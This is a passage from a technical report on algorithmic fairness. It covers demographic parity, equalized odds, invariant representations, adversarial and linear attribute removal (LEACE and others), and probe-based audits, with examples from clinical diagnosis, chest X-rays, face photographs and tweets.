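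Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be fair when the good is scarce and one group has an entrenched advantage. For example, a college may be unable to afford to fund women's sport at the level men's sport has enjoyed. Levelling down can also serve as temporary pressure, as when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Accurate diagnosis rarely fits either case, since detecting one patient's cancer does not reduce another patient's chance of detection.

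They propose minimum rates instead of equality. For example, every group might have to reach a true-positive rate of 60%, a requirement that making another group worse never helps to meet. In the example with the missing signs, group 1 already reaches 80% and could keep its result, while group 2 would have to improve from 40%. However, this approach usually lowers accuracy more than levelling down does for the same degree of equality.

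### When equal rates may be a legitimate goal

All of these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded labels, which may themselves be unjust. Suppose that 300 people in the clinic's group 2 are ill, as in group 1, but doctors have diagnosed only 100 of them. A classifier that flags exactly those 300 is right about every patient, but it makes 200 errors when scored against the records. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) notes that demographic parity may be more suitable than error-based criteria when past decisions were biased, because it does not depend on those decisions. McNamara's 2019 thesis gives the example of heavier policing of some populations, which can distort the data on who reoffends.

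*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) extends the argument to prevalences that are accurate but unjust. It points out that people's abilities and behaviour partly reflect the circumstances of their birth and upbringing, which they did not choose. It considers it unlikely that one group as a whole would make worse choices than another under just conditions. If so, a difference between groups in loan repayment, for example, is partly a product of injustice, and a lender whose decisions reproduce that difference passes the injustice on.

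Equalizing rates does not by itself correct either problem. A lender could equalize its rates by choosing the wrong people from the disadvantaged group, and the clinic could add 200 flags in group 2 without finding any undiagnosed patients. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) accepts that historical mistreatment can make current prevalences a poor guide, but recommends finding out why prevalences differ and building those reasons into the classifier's constraints.

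The reply is therefore stronger for decisions that give people an opportunity, such as loans, jobs and university places, than for diagnosis. If poverty or pollution has made an illness three times as common in group 1 as in group 2, the difference is unjust, but the additional patients are still ill. Flagging both groups at the same rate would leave some of those patients untreated or send healthy people in group 2 for tests they do not need.

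## Can a blind classifier still treat groups unequally?

A blind classifier flags every group at the same rate, but it can still make different errors in each group. Suppose the clinic's classifier flags 200 people in each group and makes as few mistakes as that rate allows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged (true-positive rate) | 200 of 300 (67%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
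| Healthy patients flagged (false-positive rate) | 0 of 700 (0%) | 100 of 900 (11%) |
| Flagged patients who are ill (precision) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All errors | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity because it flags 20% of each group. It violates equalized odds because the true-positive rates differ by 33 percentage points and the false-positive rates by 11. It misses one in three ill people in group 1 but none in group 2. A flag is also stronger evidence of illness in group 1, where everyone flagged is ill, than in group 2, where only half are.

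The classifier is wrong about 10% of the people in each group, so overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) calls equal error rates "accuracy parity". In the clinic, accuracy parity holds even though every error in group 1 is a missed illness and every error in group 2 is a false alarm.

### What each kind of invariance implies

No useful classifier could meet both demographic parity and equalized odds in this clinic. Suppose a classifier flags a share t of ill people and a share f of healthy people in both groups, as equalized odds requires. In a group with prevalence π, the share of all members that it flags is

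πt + (1 − π)f = f + π(t − f)

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the groups' flagging rates differ by 0.2(t − f), which is zero only if t = f. The classifier would then flag ill and healthy people equally often, as random flagging would. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports the same result for scores, which can satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal prevalence or the scores are useless for predicting the label.

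Parikh and colleagues applied results of this kind to representations. Their proof that marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity also works within each true label, so class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. For example, if the representation has the same distribution in every group among ill people, the classifier flags the same share of ill people in every group. The same reasoning applies to healthy people.

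| | Guarantees | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | Demographic parity | Equalized odds, calibration by group |
| Class-conditional invariance | Equalized odds | Demographic parity, calibration by group |

These conflicts arise when the label is related to the attribute and the scores carry some information about the label. Class-conditional invariance and calibration conflict only if the predictions are also imperfect, since a perfect classifier satisfies both equalized odds and calibration.

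The clinic example illustrates that last conflict. Suppose a class-conditionally invariant classifier gives a high score to 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. In group 1, 240 ill and 140 healthy people receive the high score, so 63% of them are ill. In group 2, 80 ill and 180 healthy people receive it, so 31% of them are ill. A single risk estimate for that score therefore can't be right for both groups.

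Class-conditional invariance is also stricter than the fairness criterion it guarantees. Equalized odds for decisions requires groups to have equal true-positive and false-positive rates at the chosen threshold, whereas invariance requires the entire distribution of scores to be the same across groups among people with the same label. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) attribute the conflict between invariance and calibration to this extra strictness in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, an earlier version of the 2026 study. Well-calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates across groups when a threshold is applied.

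### When prevalence changes

Disease prevalence can change after training. New diagnostic criteria may identify more cases in one group, or a new contraceptive pill may affect women's health but not men's. Parikh and colleagues proved that class-conditional invariance still holds after such a change, provided that the ill people and the healthy people in each group each look as they did before. Marginal invariance generally does not hold after the change.

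The classifier that flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people would flag 32% of each group if 20% of each group were ill, satisfying both demographic parity and equalized odds. With the clinic's actual prevalences, it flags 38% of group 1 and 26% of group 2. The same network still has equal true-positive and false-positive rates across the groups, but the parity gap has grown from 0 to 12 points.

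Parikh and colleagues observed this when they trained networks on data with equal prevalences and tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalences. With marginal invariance, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end), but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

Petersen and colleagues warn that both kinds of invariance are properties of a network on a particular data set. So a hospital cannot assume that a blind classifier will also be blind for its own patients, especially if developers carefully selected the training and test images.

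### Experiments on records and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested the theory on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were to predict income, occupation, local crime rates, credit default and reoffending. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (here, fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert images, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

To create large differences in prevalence, the researchers deleted half of the positive cases from the group with lower prevalence, which was women in the X-ray data. In the Dutch census training data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men with a high-level occupation, the outcome to be predicted.

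The main experiments used fair normalizing flows instead of an adversary. This method estimates each group's distribution explicitly and trains the network to bring the distributions together. The table shows results for the Dutch data and for edema at the strongest setting. The precision gap is the difference in precision between the groups. The calibration gap compares, between groups, how far the average predicted risk is from the actual share of positives.

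| | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Precision gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch census** | | | | | | |
| Standard training | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| **Edema** | | | | | | |
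| Standard training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap but increased the equalized-odds gap sixfold. On average, the network overestimated women's chance of having a high-level occupation by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by the same amount.

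The researchers then left the Dutch representation unchanged and equalized only the distributions of the final scores. This preserved more accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26 and the calibration gap was again 0.44. The unfairness therefore came mainly from requiring equal score distributions, and much less from the method used to equalize them.

On the X-rays, marginal invariance halved the equalized-odds gap for edema and reduced it from 0.09 to 0.05 for cardiomegaly, but the precision and calibration gaps grew on both tasks. Across all seven tasks, it increased the equalized-odds gap in four and reduced it in three. These results are consistent with the theory, in which exact marginal invariance cannot eliminate the gap but can leave a smaller one than standard training.

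The edema results also depended on how strongly the researchers enforced marginal invariance. The equalized-odds gap was 0.02 at the middle of three strengths but 0.05 at the highest, so partial removal of the sensitive information did better on this measure than stronger removal. The calibration gap rose at every step, from 0.01 after standard training to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 at the three strengths.

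Class-conditional invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap on every task except the small crime data set, and it usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance. They also caution that they created the differences in prevalence artificially and that the gaps depend on the threshold. On US census data, for example, marginal invariance gave an equalized-odds gap of 0.40 at the threshold they chose but only 0.06 at 0.5, where the classifier made few positive predictions for anyone.

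The adversarial networks they trained on the X-rays still encoded patients' sex. For edema, a probe could predict sex from the networks' representations with an AUROC of 0.95, whether or not the adversary received the true label. The equalized-odds gap was 0.03 without the label and 0.07 with it, and the diagnostic AUROC was about 0.84 in both cases. The study does not report the prevalences for these runs, so the gaps are hard to compare with those in the table. They also aren't evidence that blindness makes diagnosis fairer, because these networks were not blind to sex.

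### Treating similar patients differently

Another problem with class-conditional invariance is that a label such as "ill" covers both mild and severe cases, and the mix may differ between groups. Equal error rates can hide this problem.

Suppose severity among ill people is spread evenly from 4 to 10 in group 1 and from 1 to 7 in group 2. If the encoder preserves the order of severity within each group but must give both groups the same distribution, it has to represent a typical group 1 patient, with a severity of 7, the same way as a typical group 2 patient, with a severity of 4. A patient with a severity of 5 will then look like a mild case in group 1 but a fairly serious one in group 2.

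The encoder could avoid this by discarding severity altogether, but that might remove information a doctor needs. If it keeps severity, it has to process similar patients differently according to their group. Petersen and colleagues therefore argue that invariance may require the encoder to treat groups unequally before it produces the final representation. A test of that representation could fail to detect group membership even though the encoder had used it.

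In a second example, breast or fat tissue obscures the relevant part of a scan more often in one group. A good classifier should be less confident about those scans. Invariance would require equally confident scores for both groups, which would hide a real difference in how much the scans show.

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) found a similar conflict between equal outcomes and equal treatment. They proved that the most accurate classifier with equal positive rates uses a different threshold for each group. For example, an employer who wants equal hiring rates could start with the most accurate predictions of who will do well, then hire the most promising rejected candidates from one group and reject the least promising accepted candidates from the other. Two candidates with the same predicted performance could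 then be treated differently because of their groups.

A classifier can follow this rule without receiving the attribute as an input. If it can infer gender from a photograph, it can apply different thresholds to women and men. This is another case of redundant encoding, but here the classifier uses the encoded attribute to equalize outcomes.

If other features reveal the attribute only partly, such a correction can harm members of the group it should help. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that hired people based only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. They then trained a classifier to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, using gender in training but not for predictions. The classifier favoured long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women, so it rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have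 hired and accepted some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would have rejected.

### Two heads merged into one

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for this behaviour in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA with a penalty that grew with the difference between two groups' average scores. For each of 72 pairs of a label and a sensitive attribute, such as "smiling" and "young", they trained 12 networks with different penalty strengths. They then used a linear probe to predict the sensitive attribute from each network's representation.

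In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to predict from the network's representations, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the label was "attractive" and the attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. The penalty pushes networks towards demographic parity, but it depends only on average scores, and a network can equalize those by recognising gender and adjusting the scores accordingly.

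To test whether the networks behaved this way, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does so openly. It has one encoder and two heads, one for the label and one for gender. Unlike an adversary, the gender head trains together with the encoder, which learns to make gender easier to predict. After training, the researchers combined the heads' scores:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ · m(x) + a₂

Here f(x) is the label head's score for picture x, and m(x) is the gender head's score, which is close to 1 for men and 0 for women. The network predicts "yes" if F(x) is above zero. The researchers searched for the values of a₁ and a₂ that gave the most accurate predictions while keeping the parity gap within a chosen limit.

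Suppose a₁ is −1 and a₂ is 0.6, and a woman and a man both have a label score of −0.5. The woman's total is −0.5 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.1, so she gets a "yes". The man's total is −0.5 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.9, so he gets a "no", which means the formula in effect sets a lower threshold for women than for men.

Both scores are weighted sums of the same representation, so a single head can replace the two. Its weights are the label head's weights plus a₁ times the gender head's. The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary classifier, so its design does not show that it adjusts scores by gender. It was nearly as accurate as the method of Lipton and colleagues, which requires each person's gender.

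Lohaus and colleagues then chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate the networks trained with the penalty. On the "attractive" task, the imitation matched a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random starting point. They also reversed the process, subtracting a multiple of the gender score from a penalised network's score to recover the decisions of a network trained without the penalty.

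They used the imitation to estimate how many decisions depended on perceived gender, replacing each person's gender score with the median score of the other gender. On the "attractive" task, this changed up to 30% of decisions in the networks closest to parity, compared with about 7% from retraining with a different random start. On the "smiling" task, where the penalty had reduced the parity gap only from 0.15 to 0.10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

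These experiments covered penalties and a method that changes training labels to equalize positive rates, but not adversarial removal. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect their findings to apply to methods that remove the attribute from the representation, at least not in the last layer. They left open whether such networks recognise the attribute in earlier layers. Petersen and colleagues' argument suggests that some would have to, but neither study tested this.

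### Invariant representations and invariant models

People who worry that a classifier encodes race or sex often worry specifically that it will give different diagnoses to two patients with the same physical condition. Petersen and colleagues point out that preventing this requires an invariant model, which is different from an invariant representation. A model is invariant if its prediction stays the same when only the attribute changes.

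A classifier that diagnoses perfectly in the clinic can meet this requirement. If it relies only on signs of disease, changing a patient's group but not those signs leaves the diagnosis the same. But its representation cannot be marginally invariant, because disease prevalence differs between the groups. Conversely, the encoder in the severity example can produce an invariant representation and still treat similar patients differently.

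When the attribute is sensitive, model invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, a criterion from the 2017 paper of that name. A counterfactual is what would have been true if the attribute had been different. In theory, an invariant model stays invariant on every data set, whatever the prevalences.

In images, it is hard to decide what "everything else fixed" means. Sex affects the shape of the torso, the distribution of tissue, the size of organs and how some diseases appear. Changing all of these in a woman's chest X-ray would produce a typically male X-ray. A classifier that had to ignore all these changes would have to satisfy equalized odds for its scores, which brings back the conflict with calibration. A developer could instead require invariance to only some of the changes, but would need to know which physical differences sex causes and which are only correlated with it.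 Petersen and colleagues knew of no work in medical imaging that had done this.

They add that categories such as race and gender are partly social conventions, which makes the counterfactual image even harder to define. A network trained only on the diagnosis might instead learn the relevant physical differences as matters of degree, which could serve nonbinary or mixed-race patients better than fixed categories. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealised picture of what networks learn.

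### Counterfactual fairness in photographs of faces

Counterfactual images are easier to make for faces than for X-rays. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA and in LFW, another collection of face photographs. Five annotators discarded poor edits, which left 230 CelebA images and 144 LFW images. Five other annotators judged that the edit had changed apparent sex correctly in 97% of the CelebA images and 99% of the LFW images.

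The researchers measured counterfactual disparity, the share of pictures for which the classifier's prediction changes after the edit, and the equalized-odds gap on the original test pictures. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and the LFW task was to recognise a smile. Counterfactual pairing, one of the methods they tested, trains a network to give each picture and its edited version similar representations.

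| | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Standard training | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |
| **LFW** | | | |
| Standard training | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 |

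Counterfactual pairing made predictions much less sensitive to the edit, but the equalized-odds gap grew slightly on both collections. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. Editing a person's beard, jawline or skin texture leaves their hair length the same, so a network can ignore all the edited features and still treat women and men differently because of their hair.

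They tested this explanation by editing hair length in CelebA pictures. The edits changed 15% of the standard network's predictions and 20% of the predictions after counterfactual pairing, so the network had apparently replaced one shortcut with another. Jung and colleagues also proved that the equalized-odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier is limited by how strongly its predictions depend on such a correlated feature.

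Their remedy, listed in the table as counterfactual distillation, uses the standard network as a teacher because that network relies less on hair length than the one trained with pairing. The method averages the teacher's representations of each photograph and its edited version, then trains a new network to produce that average for both. Editing hair length changed only 11% of the new network's predictions, and the equalized-odds gap on CelebA fell by almost three-quarters.

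The counterfactual figures come from small samples. On CelebA, the improvement from pairing amounts to about 18 of the 230 pictures. The edits were also imperfect, because the editing model tended to remove make-up from women's faces and the annotators had to accept this as part of the change.

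## How can we tell whether the attribute has been removed?

Adversarial training often removes less information about an attribute than it appears to. On CIFAR-10S, for example, a probe could still identify a picture's format 78.2% of the time. Developers therefore need a way to test removal. They already have the adversary's accuracy at the end of training, but accuracy no better than guessing is weak evidence that the attribute has been removed.

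An adversary's accuracy may be near chance because the adversary is too weak, or because the encoder has hidden the information from that adversary only. The adversary must also adapt to an encoder that keeps changing, so its accuracy can stay near chance throughout training even if the encoder leaks the attribute at every step. A probe trained afterwards can detect the attribute more easily because the encoder is fixed.

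### Fresh probes on text models

Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg demonstrated the problem with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their classifiers predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on the same tweets, using the same architecture as the adversary. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

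With sentiment as the task and race as the attribute, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the fresh probe reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7%. Results were similar for the other combinations of task and attribute, even though the adversary's accuracy always ended near 50%.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, after adversarial training |
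|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy at predicting race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries the classifier could no longer learn the task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed the attribute completely. When they skewed the data so that race was correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries made the leak worse.

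A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned the probe results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). The age and gender labels had come from only 436 Twitter users, so a probe might have learned patterns peculiar to that sample. The team repeated the age and gender experiments and tested the probes on tweets by other users, and on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts.

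On held-out tweets from the original collection, the probes were still right 53% to 54% of the time after adversarial training. On the new collections, they were right 48% to 53% of the time, except for age in blogs, where they reached 55.1%. But probes on encoders trained without an adversary also fell to between 50% and 52% on the new collections. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the original experiments did not show that either kind of encoder was biased beyond one sample of data. They added that their findings do not show whether adversarial training works.

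They trained every probe on the original tweets, so a low score on blogs shows only that the cues from those tweets did not carry over. A probe trained on blogs might have found other cues. They also did not re-examine race, for which the original leak was largest. A hospital that wants to know whether an encoder reveals its patients' sex should therefore test probes on new patients and train some probes on its own scans.

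### A wider search for leaks

The probes in these experiments all had the same architecture. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead used automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of classifiers and settings and keeps the best. They ran it about 110,000 times on representations from eight removal methods and six data sets, none of which contained images. For each method, they increased the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

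Four of the eight methods, including adversarial training with gradient reversal, had serious trouble removing the attribute. The software still predicted it well above chance at many or all fairness weights. The other four methods add random noise to the representation or round its numbers coarsely, and with these the software's predictions approached chance level at high fairness weights.

Cerrato and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this difference. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, the representation identifies the input exactly. The mutual information between representation and attribute is then the same as between input and attribute, however long the network trains against an adversary. Training can only make the information harder to extract. This result does not apply to networks with noise or rounding, which can turn different inputs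 into the same output. It also does not apply to networks with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, but an adversarial classifier with ReLU still did not remove the attribute consistently.

How much a leak matters depends on who will use the representation. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier's decisions were fairly even across groups, although its representation still revealed the attribute. A developer who will use only one task head can measure the fairness of its predictions directly. But if the developer shares the representation, others could train any classifier on it, so the developer needs much stronger evidence that the attribute has been removed.

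### What a sound test involves

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, designed a more careful audit for representations of images. It has five main steps:

1. Freeze the encoder, along with any further processing that removes the attribute.
2. Use different people for removing the attribute, training the probes and testing them. Nobody's images should appear in more than one of these sets.
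3. Train both linear and nonlinear probes. The nonlinear ones in this study were small networks with two hidden layers.
4. Measure how well the probes predict the attribute overall, and also among people with the same true label.
5. Shuffle the attribute labels in the probes' training data and repeat the test, to find out how high a score can be by luck.

The fourth step is the least common. An overall score can be high only because the label itself gives the attribute away. If π₁ and π₂ are the prevalences in two groups, a probe that knows only the true label has an AUROC of

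0.5 + |π₁ − π₂| / 2

In the clinic, this again gives 0.60. If a representation reveals nothing about the group beyond the diagnosis, no probe can score above 0.60, so a higher score is evidence of an additional leak. The comparison of dataset and model leakage on COCO used similar reasoning.

A score below that ceiling does not rule out a leak. Suppose half the women and half the men in a hospital are ill, and the representation is a single number that is 1 for ill women and healthy men and 0 for everyone else. Half of each sex has a 1, so the number alone does not help predict sex. But anyone who also knows that a patient is ill can use the number to determine the patient's sex with certainty.

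He and colleagues therefore gave some probes the true label as an extra input and calculated

within-label AUROC = v₀ · AUROC₀ + v₁ · AUROC₁

where AUROC₀ and AUROC₁ are the probe's scores among people with a negative and a positive label. The weights v₀ and v₁ add up to 1 and reflect how many pairs of people from different groups each label contains. They recommend reporting the two scores separately as well, because an average can hide a leak that affects only one label. Even a thorough audit can find only the leaks that its probes are able to detect.

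### Equalizing the averages

An alternative to training against an adversary is to calculate the removal directly. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that changes a finished representation so that no linear probe can detect the attribute. In this report's notation, it replaces the representation Z with

r(Z) = Z − Σ^(1/2) · P · Σ^(−1/2) · (Z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the average and rescales the result so that it varies equally in every direction, a step called whitening. P then picks out the part that lies along the line between the two groups' averages. The formula then undoes the rescaling of that part and subtracts it from the original representation. Of all linear corrections that achieve this protection, LEACE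 makes the smallest average squared change to the representation.

Suppose a representation has two numbers and needs no rescaling. The data include equally many women and men, whose averages are (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4). The line between these averages has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A scan at (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units in that direction, so LEACE subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). After LEACE corrects every scan this way, both groups' averages are (0, 0).

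Once both groups have the same average representation, a linear probe cannot achieve a lower loss by using the representation than by ignoring it. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so its average score for a group equals its score for that group's average representation, which is the same for both groups. Standard losses such as cross-entropy are convex, which means that the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their mean. Giving everyone the mean score would therefore do at least as well.

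Nonlinear probes can detect differences between groups even when the groups' averages are the same. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for all men, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove and a linear probe is useless. A probe that squares the number identifies everyone's sex correctly.

The guarantee for linear probes also holds only for the data used to calculate the formula. Averages in that sample differ slightly from averages for new people, so a small linear leak can remain. The leak grows as the representation gets longer and shrinks as the sample gets larger.

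### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA with four ready-made encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. They used 85 pairs of labels, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to remove. In one pair, the task was to detect heavy make-up and the attribute was wearing earrings. The table shows averages over all pairs, with the range across the encoders.

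| Test after LEACE | AUROC for the removed attribute |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear probe, new people | 0.54–0.55 |
| Nonlinear probe, new people | 0.86–0.90 |
| Better of the two kinds, given the task label, within labels | 0.86–0.90 |

The first result is exactly 0.5 for every pair and encoder, but the formula guarantees this, so we can't use it to predict results for other probes or other people. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original within-label leak, measured as the AUROC above 0.5, so a developer who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone.

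### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The main example in He et al. concerns privacy rather than fairness. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can train classifiers to detect a collapsed lung, but it doesn't want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube, a drain used in treatment. The same mathematics applies to any attribute with two values, but the sizes of the effects may differ for demographic attributes such as sex or race.

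The 19,237 X-rays came from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The lung had collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without one, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. This link is much stronger than the one between illness and group in the clinic. The table shows results for representations from RAD-DINO. Its last column is for He and colleagues' variant of LEACE, which corrects the averages separately for each diagnosis.

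| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting a chest tube** | | | |
| Overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Within diagnoses, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| **Detecting a collapsed lung** | | | |
| Linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE version would have passed two common checks. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. With shuffled labels, the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.578.

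The linear diagnostic classifier's AUROC fell by 0.176, while the nonlinear classifier's fell by only 0.021. LEACE had made the information mostly inaccessible to linear classifiers, which hindered linear diagnosis more than it hindered a determined attempt to find the tubes.

### Why LEACE shifts the diagnosis

A linear diagnostic classifier is subject to the same guarantee as a linear probe. After LEACE, its average score has to be the same for patients with and without a tube, even though a collapsed lung is far more common among those with one. If the classifier still separates the two diagnoses by the same distance d in both groups, it can meet this requirement only by shifting one group's scores:

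shift = −(π₁ − π₂) · d

Suppose a collapsed lung raises the score by 10 points, and 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube. For the two groups to have the same average score, patients with a tube must score 7.7 points lower than patients without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

| | Lung not collapsed | Lung collapsed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
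| No tube | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Tube | −7.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

A patient with a tube and a collapsed lung now scores only 2.3 points above a patient with neither. Real scores vary from patient to patient, so many such pairs end up in the wrong order. In the X-rays, He and colleagues found this pattern. When they compared collapsed lungs with images showing neither a collapse nor a tube, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 for collapsed lungs without a tube, but from 0.95 to 0.61 for those with one. Comparisons between patients with and without a tube accounted for 73% of the total drop.

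The shift is a linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. He and colleagues proved that when the label and the attribute are related, a linear score that is useful for the task cannot have the same average in both groups, both overall and within each label. In the clinic, the shift would be a fifth of the distance between ill and healthy patients, and it would lower the scores of group 1, where the illness is more common.

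Developers can estimate this loss before they remove anything. On CelebA, a formula based on the original representations and the strength of the link predicted the loss from comparisons between groups to within about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### Removing the attribute within each label

Task-conditional LEACE avoids the shift by keeping the difference between groups that comes from the diagnosis. It finds the direction between the averages with and without a tube separately for patients with a collapsed lung and for the others, then removes both directions. A hospital needs diagnosis and tube labels to fit this correction, but not to apply it to new images.

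This reduced the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. When He and colleagues compared only images without a tube, the AUROC was also higher than with LEACE (0.854 against 0.808), so the improvement did not come only from the classifier using tubes as a shortcut. But the correction did not hide the tubes any better than LEACE did, as the within-diagnosis AUROCs were statistically indistinguishable (0.767 against 0.771 with LEACE).

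The evidence for the method is weaker outside this case. In the third of CelebA pairs with the strongest links, the method removed about two-thirds of the loss from comparisons between groups. It made almost no difference for the rest. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement fell short of the significance threshold that He and colleagues had set in advance. The X-ray experiment is also a single example, and each test set had only about 34 images showing a tube but no collapse.

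Some corrections make the attribute easier to find. When He and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses each image's own attribute label to subtract the average difference between groups, a nonlinear probe's within-diagnosis AUROC on BiomedCLIP rose from 0.803 to 0.946. EleutherAI, the research organisation that published LEACE, gives a similar warning about its own variant that also uses each case's attribute label. For example, suppose a number in the representation is always a whole number but averages 0.3 higher for women. Subtracting 0.3 from every woman's value makes the averages equal, but now only women have values that are not whole numbers.

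### Erasers for nonlinear information

Several newer methods try to remove nonlinear as well as linear information about the attribute. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) describe a method that they say does not depend on the failure of any particular probe. It first converts the representation into a longer list of numbers, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the original numbers. A nonlinear difference between groups in the original numbers can then appear as a difference between the groups' averages in the new ones. KINDER removes the directions in which these averages differ, and can then remove differences in spread and in the shape of the distribution.

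KINDER's theory guarantees that groups become equal on the statistics the developer chose to compare. Complete independence from the attribute follows only if those statistics capture every difference between the groups, which is a much stronger assumption.

Mogharabin and colleagues evaluated KINDER mainly by accuracy and by gaps between groups, on text, hospital records, eye scans and CelebA. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 92.2%, while the gender gap, an average of four fairness measures, fell only from 6.6 to 6.3. Because these results measure the quality and fairness of predictions, a newly trained nonlinear probe might still recover the attribute. The most direct evidence of removal comes from a collection of tweets. Equalizing only averages reduced a measure of statistical dependence between representation and attribute by 2.5%, while KINDER's strongest version reduced it by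 57%, which is a large reduction but not complete removal.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents another nonlinear eraser, tested on short biographies. In a plot of the representations after erasure, two professions form separate clusters, and women and men are thoroughly mixed within each. A plot can miss differences that a probe would find, so this too is weaker evidence than a test with fresh probes on new people.

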